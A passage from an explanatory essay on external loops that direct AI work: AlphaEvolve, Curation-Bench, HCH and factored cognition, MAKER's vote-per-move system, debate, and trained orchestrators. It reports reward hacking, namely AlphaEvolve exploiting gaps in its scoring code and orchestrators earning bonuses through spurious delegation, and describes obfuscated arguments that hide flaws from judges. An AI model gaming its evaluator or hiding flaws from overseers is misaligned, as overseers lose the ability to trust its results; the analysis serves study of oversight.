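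Apparently the model had been making modest improvements to a modest design, and the information that something much better existed was enough to change what it tried. Georgiev and colleagues found more generally that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by a specialist in the problem than when used by others. Much of the direction in such a run comes from human knowledge supplied beforehand.

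### Tightening the rules on an agent

AlphaEvolve's worker model never chooses which program to work on or when to drop an approach, whereas a self-directed agent chooses both. Agents that work under a protocol fall between the two, with widely varying freedom. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of making the protocol stricter.

Their test, Curation-Bench, gives a coding agent a pool of about 665,000 training examples, most of which pair a picture with questions and answers. The agent selects 10,000. Fixed code trains a small image-reading model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the selection, tests it on eight benchmarks and returns the scores. The agent then revises its selection. A session has ten such iterations. The agent can't alter the training recipe or the tests, so code controls the budget and the evaluator, as in AlphaEvolve.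 Sessions differ in how freely the agent chooses what to try next.

Kang and colleagues ran three sessions in each of five conditions, using the agent Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7. Under the *open prompt*, the agent got the task, the constraints and the commands. Two conditions added optional help. One offered a list of *data strategies*, such as balancing sources and removing duplicates, and the other offered a library of cards summarising *research papers*. The remaining two conditions imposed rules. Under *self-research*, the agent had to write an observation, a hypothesis, an expected effect and a minimal change before each attempt, citing concrete evidence. Under *adapt papers*, it had to base each attempt on a particular published method and try methods from three other categories before returning to the same category. Both sets of rules banned a list of overused tricks.

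| Condition | Mean score | Lowest and highest | Tried a new kind of method | Improved the score | Shallow changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 | 27% | 30% | 47% |
| Data strategies (optional) | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 | 43% | 23% | 46% |
| Research papers (optional) | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 | 38% | 27% | 37% |
| Self-research (binding) | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 | 34% | 23% | 9% |
| Adapt papers (binding) | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 | 67% | 20% | 0% |

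A session's score is the best of its ten attempts. The three right-hand columns show shares of attempts. For comparison, the model scores 28.8 with no such training, 31.9 on average with 10,000 examples picked at random, and 37.1 with the whole pool.

Optional advice changed what the agent considered more than what it ran. When given the list of strategies, the agent tried new kinds of method more often, but its best score stayed at 34.0. Its plans mentioned training dynamics and semantic clustering, but it then went back to adjusting the proportions of the sources. Kang and colleagues call this rational over a short horizon. A small adjustment to a working method has a fair chance of a small gain, while an unfamiliar method takes a lot of coding and may well fail.

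In the best session under the adapt-papers protocol, the agent's random baseline scored 32.2. The agent then adapted five published methods, including clustering the examples for variety, having a language model rate their quality and removing near-duplicates, but all five scored below the baseline. On the sixth attempt, it chose the examples that the untrained model predicted worst and scored 33.7. It noted that the hardest examples probably included corrupt ones. Three attempts later, it filtered out those with the most extreme errors in the answers and reached 34.9. Only two of the ten attempts improved on the best score so far, a lower rate than under the open prompt, but the session found a method that no open-prompt session did.

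The protocol's rotation rule works a little like AlphaEvolve's bins. Both keep a search from following the latest score too closely, using a rule that somebody wrote before the search began.

The self-research protocol shows that more discipline does not always help. The agent cited evidence in 91 per cent of its attempts and made few shallow changes, yet the mean fell to 32.9, probably in part because the protocol asks for a *minimal* change each time. In one session, the agent argued carefully for moving 200 of its 10,000 examples from one source to another, and predicted a gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points. Scores vary by about 0.3 points between random selections, so the agent could hardly have told whether the change worked. It also misquoted an earlier result in the evidence that the protocol required, giving a benchmark score of 26.0 where the log has 28.7.

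The rise in new kinds of method, from 27 to 67 per cent, is large, and a similar rise occurred with another agent. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, went from three new kinds in ten attempts to nine, and its score rose from 33.5 to 34.3. With self-research its score fell to 33.0, so the conditions rank in the same order for both agents.

The evidence on scores is weaker. Each condition had only three sessions, and the best score, 34.9, comes from a single session. The worst adapt-papers session barely beat the best of ten random selections (32.5). The means differ by 0.3, which is half the gain from taking the best of ten random selections instead of their average. The published open-prompt figures are also slightly inconsistent, because three sessions with a low of 32.5 and a high of 34.0 can't average more than about 33.5. The choice of model matters as much as the protocol. With Claude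 Sonnet 4.6, the open prompt scored 34.2, above the adapt-papers mean for Opus 4.7.

Kang and colleagues say they can't tell which part of the binding protocols made the difference, because the protocols change several things at once, including the citations, the record-keeping, the rotation and the bans. A further limit is that Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the labels for new, effective and shallow attempts and was also the agent being judged.

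Even under the strictest protocol, the agent chose which weakness to address, which paper to draw on and how to turn the method into code. The research rules were also instructions in a prompt, so the agent could fail to follow them, whereas AlphaEvolve's worker model cannot skip line 7. Curation-Bench is therefore good evidence that outside rules can change how a model explores, but it provides little evidence about a model that makes no control decisions.

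### Where a fixed program fails

A search like AlphaEvolve's needs a score that a computer can calculate on its own. Novikov and colleagues name this as its main limitation, since scientists can simulate or automate only some experiments. At the plant, a laboratory comparison of solder pastes takes three days, so a search through 1,000 candidates, one after another, would take more than eight years.

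A search sometimes needs a score that distinguishes near misses from distant ones. One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which each touches all the others. The obvious score is the number that touch, but it gives two cylinders that almost touch no more credit than two that are far apart. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster. Whoever wrote that score had to know what partial success looks like, which is a large part of knowing how to direct the search.

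When the score is wrong, the loop optimizes for the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the scoring code. Suppose a problem requires a curve that never drops below zero. A computer can't check every point on the curve, so the evaluator checks a few hundred. A curve that dips below zero between those points passes the check, and if the dip improves its score, the selection rule keeps it and uses it to produce new candidates. The worker model doesn't have to intend to cheat; it only has to suggest something that happens to improve the score. In other cases the search drifted towards trivial solutions that were stable but useless, until someone designed a better evaluator.

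The plant could easily make this kind of mistake. If its program scored production plans by the share of boards that pass the final test, one of the highest-scoring plans would be to stop making the new design. That would bring the share back up to 96 per cent without fixing the fault.

DeepMind's engineers guarded against such errors with checks outside the loop. When AlphaEvolve devised a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, they tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured its effect again after installing it. The rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. These checks work when the engineers know what a bad outcome would look like.

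Restating the problem, the blank in the table, is harder for a search program to do. In Knuth's puzzle of the three round trips, a program could score each candidate rule by the share of cube sizes from 3 to 16 for which it gives valid tours. The rule Claude found works only for odd sizes, so it would score one half. The program would store it as a partial answer and keep trying to improve it. Knuth and Stappers could see that the rule was a complete answer for odd sizes and that the even sizes were a separate question. To act on that, the program would need a new evaluator, which its loop cannot write.

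People do this work between runs, and estimates of how long it takes vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues needed, on average, a few hours at most to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematical discovery, describes specialists who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the scores that would guide the system to valid solutions. The problems probably explain the difference. Georgiev and colleagues took theirs from the mathematical literature, and most of them already came down to making some number as large or as small as possible. When nobody has yet worked out what to measure, most of the inquiry happens before the program starts.

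A model could do some of this too. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve might choose its own search settings, which they describe as a step towards greater autonomy. The evaluator would still determine what survives. If a model could rewrite `evaluate`, however, no fixed line of code would tie the search to what the user originally asked for.

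## Splitting the task into small steps answered separately

A search program like AlphaEvolve needs a score because the worker model produces complete candidates, and the program has no other way to tell good ones from bad. Another kind of external loop can work without a score. Somebody divides the question into parts, and those into smaller parts, until a worker can answer each one correctly in one go. The loop then only has to hand out the parts and combine the answers. People concerned with AI safety were working on this idea, called decomposition, before language models were good enough to be the workers.

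### A person with a hundred assistants

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an idealised version in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). In it, a person can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she also had such a machine, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for the post's title. He thought it was the best precise model available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one.

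The research organisation Ought set out to test the idea. Its *Factored Cognition* explains it in more practical terms, starting from the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. She can look up facts and do calculations, but she can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose that in that time she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer comes back at once, and each has 100 copies of its own to delegate to.

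If each person works for at most 15 minutes and delegates to a hundred others, three levels of delegation involve just over a million people and about 250,000 hours of thought, or some 126 working years. The person at the top would have nine seconds to read each of her hundred answers, so the answers have to be short and make sense to someone who hasn't seen the work behind them.

Ought calls this *factored cognition*, which means solving difficult problems through small contributions from workers who mostly don't know the larger context. Developers can record what people do in these short tasks, train a model to imitate it, and then apply the model repeatedly to build up the larger tree of tasks. This is a central part of iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's plan for safe AI. Ought also sees factored cognition as a basis for process-based training, which rewards the steps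 of reasoning rather than their outcome.

If the plant's engineer worked this way, she would split "Why did the yield fall?" into whether the tester had changed and whether the boards had changed, and pass both questions down. Several levels below, an assistant would get two columns of humidity readings and have to say which was higher. That assistant has no control over the inquiry and can't even tell that it is about circuit boards. But everyone who splits a question decides what the people below will look at and how much effort it gets. In HCH they are all copies of the same person, so if that person is trustworthy, nobody else's aims influence the inquiry. It is unclear whether difficult thinking can be done in such small steps.

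### Ought's experiments with people

Ought built a web app called Mosaic in which people could break a question into sub-questions, and those into further ones. Ought (2018) reported in July that it had run only informal experiments, in which one person did the whole breakdown. This avoided the main difficulty, because someone who splits a question and then answers the pieces remembers what the pieces are for. Ought planned trials with about five people to see how much harder the work became when each was isolated from the others. By December, it had also built Relay, an app without the tree of questions, so that participants could find their own ways of dividing a task.

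In the Relay experiments, people worked on mathematical programming puzzles one after another, with ten minutes each. The discussion under *Solving Math Problems by Relay* mentions a puzzle about prime numbers that divided well. It needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a participant could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Because primality has an exact definition and well-known tests, one person can say precisely what the piece must do and another can supply it. Good notes also help in a relay, since the next person lacks the earlier context, and the experiment led one participant to change how they document unfinished projects so that they can resume them faster.

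A further experiment, which Ought wrote up in January 2020, had people evaluate arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

This work showed that some parts of a problem can be split off and answered separately, but not that a whole hard problem can be solved this way. The early experiments were small, and according to Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, they used people who already knew the research background. A failure would not have been strong evidence against the method either, because it might need a far larger tree of helpers. One ambition at the time was for people with limited time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read, and even supporters didn't expect a small group to manage it. Language models have since made very large trees affordable.

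### One call for each move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), from Cognizant's AI laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin, uses the Tower of Hanoi as its task. In this puzzle, a stack of disks of different sizes sits on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks.

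Researchers had earlier asked single models to write out the whole list of moves. Those models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves. Beyond about eight disks they failed completely, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that any model that can run code could solve the puzzle with a few lines, but they wanted to know how many dependent steps a language model could carry out without such tools.

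The MAKER system uses several separate calls for each move. Each call starts afresh with a prompt containing the rules, a procedure to follow, the previous move and the current position. The worker model answers with the next move and the resulting position. The code copies the winning answer into the next prompt, and nothing else passes from one move to the next.

The code decides each move by a vote, requesting answers until one leads every other by three votes. It discards an answer before counting it if the answer is longer than 750 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) or doesn't follow the required format, because both are signs of confusion. At move 539,011, for example, the model treated disk 2 as free to move in one answer, although disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves where there should have been exactly one, and repeated its reasoning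 until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, which the researchers had allowed in the early rounds so that they could study such cases. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter ones about one time in a thousand. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error. But it did reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the moves where the vote is most likely to choose a wrong answer.

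Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong. They used these error rates to calculate the lead each model would need for a 95 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle, and what that would cost.

| Model | Wrong answers per move | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
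| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per token, but would have cost twelve times as much to use because it needs so many more votes. The cheaper gpt-oss-20B was available only through a less reliable service.

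The system got all 1,048,575 moves right. The great majority needed only the first three votes, but move 10,241 took 18. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some calls read one peg's list backwards. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and proposed putting disk 13 on it. Disk 2 was on top, so the move was illegal. These wrong answers were counted as two separate groups, because some calls put disk 13 at the start of the list in the new position and others put it at the end. If the code had compared only the moves, the right answer would have had to beat both groups combined.

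### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer leads the other by *k* votes.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it must contain *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. In this mirror image the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*). Dividing one probability by the other shows that the right answer's win is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image, whatever *w* is. Every possible win has such a mirror image, so the overall chances of the two answers stand in the same ratio. One of them eventually wins, so the two chances add up to 1, which gives

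P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The whole task succeeds only if every move does, so the chance of success over *s* moves is this number raised to the power *s*. The results below are for calls that are right 99 per cent of the time.

| Lead *k* | Chance that a given move goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none |
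| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Increasing the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more calls and raises the chance of success from 34 to 99 per cent. Each extra vote makes an error 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. GPT-4.1 mini was right slightly more often, 99.78 per cent of the time, and at that rate the formula gives it a 99 per cent chance of success with a lead of three. Without voting, it would have made its first mistake after about 450 moves on average.

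The small step size is essential. A call that made 100 moves at once would get them all right only 37 per cent of the time. A call that made 1,000 would do so about once in 23,000 tries, so the code would have to discard or outvote nearly all of its answers.

The puzzle mostly satisfies the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes two competing answers, which is the hardest case for a given *p* because wrong votes spread over several answers are easier to beat. The more important assumption is that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. If certain moves had been reliably hard, about 20 should have failed twice. But *p* still varies between moves, as move 10,241 shows, and a single bad step can ruin the whole task.

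Voting makes matters worse when the right answer is less common than the wrong one. Suppose that only 40 per cent of calls are right on one difficult step. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time, and with a required lead of ten, it wins less than 2 per cent of the time. Voting therefore removes occasional slips but reinforces a misunderstanding that appears in most calls.

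### Who supplied the plan

Every prompt includes a procedure with two rules. If the last move was not of disk 1, the model moves disk 1 one peg clockwise. If it was, the model makes the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. For an even number of disks, following these rules solves the entire puzzle. Because the rules determine every move, the model never had to weigh one reasonable move against another in any of the calls.

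Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish *insight*, finding a plan, from *execution*, following it, and set out to study execution. They add that models usually suggest the same procedure when nobody gives them one, which is plausible for such a famous puzzle. Cognizant likewise describes the result as flawless execution of "a known plan" and leaves planning and generating ideas for later work.

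So people had settled all six control decisions before the first call. The code runs through 1,048,575 moves and stops without checking whether the tower has arrived. If someone moved a disk by hand halfway through, the calls would keep applying the two rules to the new position, and the run would end wherever the disks were. By the behavioural test, this system doesn't seek an outcome. It could still do a very long piece of work because whoever discovered the procedure had already dealt with everything that might go wrong.

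Finding the right way to split a research problem is part of the research. Claude solved Knuth's puzzle of the three round trips for odd sizes partly because it noticed, at exploration 15, that the points fall into layers. No one could have assigned one small task per layer before then.

A bad split can also hide the answer even if every assistant works perfectly. Suppose the plant's new board design makes up a quarter of production and passes the final test 76 per cent of the time, while the old designs still pass 96 per cent of the time. The average is then 91 per cent. If the engineer splits the question by assembly line, and every line makes the same mix of boards, each assistant will correctly report 91 per cent. The cause shows up only if the engineer splits by design, and the assistants can't suggest this because none of them knows the overall question.

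A model could propose the split. In a smaller experiment on long multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini divide each problem into two simpler ones and specify how to combine their answers. The model produced several candidate divisions, other calls voted for one, and the process repeated on the parts to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. Multiplication suits this method because schoolbook arithmetic offers several good ways to divide a problem, and it is easy to check that the parts add up to the whole. Meyerson and colleagues expect more open-ended problems to be harder, because the number of steps is unknown and two good ideas rarely match word for word, so the code can't simply count votes. The model in such a system also chooses the next question, so there is much less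 reason to call the direction external.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research group that became Soares's institute, raised a deeper objection years before MAKER. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argues that a system built from well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's example of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, so that people outside think a Chinese speaker is replying. If the replies include a dinner order, the man's taste in food has no influence on it. Yudkowsky thinks the man's good intentions would have no influence either. Christiano described people who each work for a single day and never see the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", whose members can't apply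 their values to a plan that none of them understands.

He also asked how any number of workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus, if each started out knowing arithmetic and had only a day, long enough to learn algebra. The workers might follow instructions that amount to running a powerful AI program, but then the program would be doing the thinking, and the workers' good character would have no effect on what it did.

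Christiano replied to these points in the same document and accepted many of them. He agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful search for results, and that then "we're back to square one". But he thought a system goes wrong because something in it optimises for the wrong thing, and he did not rely on the principle that good parts make a good whole. He wanted to start with weak workers that don't optimise for the wrong thing, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. Whether this is possible depends on how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. Ought's experiments were roughly this kind of test, but were too small to settle the question.

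They also disagreed about outside feedback. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a model for his scheme because it repeatedly trains a network to imitate the results of a longer search. Yudkowsky pointed out that a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which provides a check on the process. A tree of people consulting copies of themselves has no such check, and no evaluator like AlphaEvolve's, so it can only settle on whatever its members come to believe. Christiano agreed that his scheme could do no better than a person thinking for as long as she liked. He expected even people with short working lives to converge eventually on good enough answers.

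MAKER does little to settle this dispute, because neither man doubted that simple workers can carry out a long procedure written by somebody else. Its workers are in the position Yudkowsky describes, following rules without seeing the result they lead to. This is harmless here because the people outside understand the procedure completely. Meyerson and colleagues consider it a safety advantage that each call includes only a small part of the task, since this makes calls easier to audit and confine and leaves less opportunity for collusion. This is a good defence against a worker model with aims of its own, but it offers no protection against a harmful plan, because no worker is shown enough of the plan to object to it.

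### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with checking a long piece of reasoning from outside by testing its steps one at a time. They had human debaters and judges try a method called *debate* on physics questions. In debate, two sides argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides. Each side breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the judge follows only a few of these down to their smallest parts.

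They found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a few false steps among many true ones, and neither side knows which are false. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument of the same length, so the judge has little way to tell the two cases apart.

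Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime. A dishonest debater trying to show that it is prime picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which no known method can feasibly find. The researchers concede that a judge might see through this case, since testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. They could find no similar difference that would help a judge in the physics debates.

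The problem affects decomposition in general, because people often have good reasons that they can't break into short steps. After twenty years at the plant, the engineer may be rightly confident that the paste is not at fault. To convince someone who has never seen a circuit board, she might need hundreds of small claims, each almost certain, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate the argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that outsiders can trust such an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly or robust to a few errors. They believe many important decisions can't be justified either way.

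Voting makes a flaw less likely to be caught when most calls would miss it. If only 5 per cent of calls would detect the flaw in a step, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes reduces the chance of catching it to about 1 in 6,900.

The problem is less pressing for a decomposition than for a debate, because the experiments had a debater who was trying to deceive. If the worker model is undriven, nobody is placing flaws where they are hardest to find, and ordinary mistakes are more likely to show up when somebody looks. Theorists have also designed debate rules intended to get round obfuscated arguments, though they disagree about how much these rules help with decomposition in general. But even without a deceiver, an external loop that generates many arguments and keeps those that pass inspection will tend to keep flaws that the inspection misses, just as AlphaEvolve kept curves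 that dipped below zero between the points its evaluator checked.

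## An orchestrator that is itself a trained model

When the plant's engineer splits her question by assembly line, a fixed plan produces the same correct answer for every line but doesn't find the cause. A planner that reads the reports could infer from the identical figures that the assembly line is an unlikely cause, then request the same figures by board design, which nobody had a particular reason to do before the first reports came back.

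A programmer could write a rule for this case only after encountering it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives this as the reason for letting a model plan.

Fixed plans also fail because they contain mistakes. *AgentOrch* (2026) tested models that write a complete workflow before anything runs. Letting them revise the workflow after seeing it run improved the results. But in a comparison of three models, error messages that a checker produced before the first step were enough to achieve about three-quarters of that gain. For work that follows a known procedure, then, much of the benefit of replanning comes from correcting mistakes that can be found before the work starts. The case for keeping a planner involved is strongest where findings change the question, as they did at the plant.

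### A lead model that writes briefs

The orchestrator in Anthropic's system for the Research feature in its Claude products is a *lead agent*. When a user asks a question, the lead agent works out its approach in writing and saves the plan to a separate memory. Otherwise the plan could be lost partway through the work, because the scaffold truncates the conversation once it passes 200,000 tokens.

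The lead agent then creates *subagents*, usually three to five at a time. Each is a model with its own instructions, tools and conversation. Its brief gives an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. A subagent searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and eventually returns its findings. The lead agent waits for the whole batch and cannot redirect a subagent that is already working. It then combines their findings and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy. Otherwise it ends the research, and a separate agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

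Anthropic found that the lead agent had to write detailed briefs to stop subagents from duplicating work and leaving gaps. At first it wrote short ones, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. These subagents have more freedom than the worker models in a fixed decomposition, because each one runs a small search of its own, choosing where to look for answers to the lead agent's questions.

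Early versions of Anthropic's system created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and carried on after they had enough to answer. The engineers therefore put rules of thumb about effort in the prompts: a simple fact needs one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research needs more than ten. As instructions to a model, these rules guide the decision about effort but don't enforce it. In every run, the lead agent decides what to ask next, what counts as enough, and when to change the plan, since the scaffold's code doesn't specify these decisions.

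With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on an internal Anthropic test. Outsiders can't check the result, because the test is internal and Anthropic's post omits the two scores behind the percentage. Anthropic does describe one question, which asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the companies among subagents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

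According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2 per cent gain probably comes partly from good delegation and partly from using more tokens, and only a comparison at equal token use could separate the two.

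### Training the orchestrator and freezing the workers

Anthropic's post describes shaping the lead agent mainly through its prompt. Other developers train a model specifically to orchestrate. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) dates a wave of research on planners and orchestrators for frozen models to that year. A *frozen* model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while another model learns.

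The best-documented commercial case is the agent swarm in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, found no other public industrial system in its pool with explicitly disclosed reinforcement learning for the orchestrator. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) published more detail about a smaller system in *ToolOrchestra*, for which they trained a small language model at NVIDIA to coordinate much stronger ones.

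| | *Kimi K2.5* | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, with 8 billion weights |
| What stays frozen | The subagents, run from fixed earlier checkpoints | The models it calls, from small specialists to GPT-5 |
| Final result | A score for success and quality | 1 if solved, 0 if not |
| Splitting the work | A bonus, phased out during training | No separate reward |
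| Finishing subtasks | A bonus, phased out during training | No separate reward |
| Cost | A limit on the longest chain of steps | Money and time, counted only in solved runs |

Moonshot froze the subagents because it is hard to know which subagents to credit for a result. Suppose the swarm finds the right cause of the plant's fault although one subagent misread the humidity log. Rewarding every subagent would reinforce the misreading, while penalising them all for a wrong answer would also penalise those that had done their work properly. So Moonshot leaves the subagents' text out of the training and treats their reports as part of the environment, like the pages a search agent finds. To save computing, it begins with small subagents and switches to larger ones later.

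The orchestrator has two special tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a set of instructions, and the other assigns it a task. *Kimi K2.5* includes an example in which a user supplies 24 hours of video game recordings, in 32 files, and asks for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator gave each file to its own subagent, collected the 32 analyses, picked out what it considered the best fights and other key moments, and had nine more subagents cut clips. It used one subagent per file partly because it had a written instruction to handle large videos this way. But the user hadn't said which moments to show or asked for clips.

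### What the rewards pay for

Moonshot's reward for a run has three terms:

reward = *λ*₁ × (creating subagents) + *λ*₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The last term is the one Moonshot cares about. Moonshot includes the bonus for creating subagents because an orchestrator in training tends to settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, and might never practise delegation enough to get good at it. But an orchestrator can earn that bonus by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this *spurious parallelism* and classes it as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The bonus for finished subtasks makes empty delegation less rewarding.

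That bonus could also go wrong, because an orchestrator can raise its completion rate by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore reduces the weights on both bonuses, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

Moonshot measures the length of a run in *critical steps*. For each stage of the run, it counts the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, plus the steps of the slowest subagent, and then it adds up the stages. Suppose the plant's orchestrator sends out four subagents that take 20, 20, 20 and 60 steps. The stage counts as 61 critical steps, although the system took 121 in all. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into three parts of 20 steps each, the stage falls to 21 critical steps for the same total work. Moonshot limits critical steps in training, so an orchestrator that divides work evenly among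 its subagents can get more done before it reaches the limit.

This is a measure of time, however, and it misses some waste. Adding ten subagents that each spend 20 steps on useless work would leave the stage at 21 critical steps but raise the total from 121 to 321. Moonshot correctly notes that extra subtasks bring little benefit under this measure, but it doesn't penalize them either. K2.5's wider training also rewards saving tokens, which may reduce this waste.

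Su and colleagues train their orchestrator to account for monetary cost as well as time. It takes up to 50 turns, and on each turn it can search the web, run code or query another model. Training scores several attempts at the same task. It rescales each quantity, such as cost, so that the worst attempt in the batch gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the quantities up, weighted by a user's preferences. An attempt that fails to solve the task gets zero regardless of its cost.

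Suppose a user cares only about accuracy and cost, and weights them equally. One attempt solves the task for 10 cents, another solves it for 30 cents, and a third gives up after spending 2 cents. Their rescaled cost scores are 0.71, 0 and 1. In total, the 10-cent solution scores 1.71, the 30-cent one scores 1, and the attempt that gave up scores 0.

This scheme therefore rewards low cost only when the orchestrator solves the task. If the reward simply subtracted the cost, an orchestrator with a poor chance of solving a task would sometimes do better to stop early. Here, giving up earns zero and continuing can't earn less, so within the 50 turns the reward never favours giving up. The scheme was probably meant to prevent an orchestrator from keeping costs low by doing nothing, but it also determines how training shapes the decision about when to stop, which is one of the control decisions.

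### What the training achieves

Su and colleagues ran the small model, Qwen3-8B, as an orchestrator before and after training, with the same tools and frozen models to call, so the comparison shows what training adds. They tested both versions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests software tool use.

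| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 3.2 | 24.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B as orchestrator, before training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| The same model after training | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 with search and code, no other models | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |

Cost and time are averages over the first two tests. Most of the knowledge comes from the models that Qwen3-8B calls, since alone it answers almost none of the hardest questions. Training raised its scores by about seven points on average and cut the cost by two-thirds. Before training, it passed a lot of work to GPT-5. Afterwards it spread the work more evenly, and on τ²-Bench it called a large model in only about 40 per cent of its steps. The trained orchestrator scores only two or three points higher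 than GPT-5 but costs much less.

A strong model isn't necessarily a good orchestrator. When Su and colleagues also let GPT-5 call other models, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1 to 21.2 because it kept delegating to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. Choosing which model to call seems to be a separate skill that reward training can teach.

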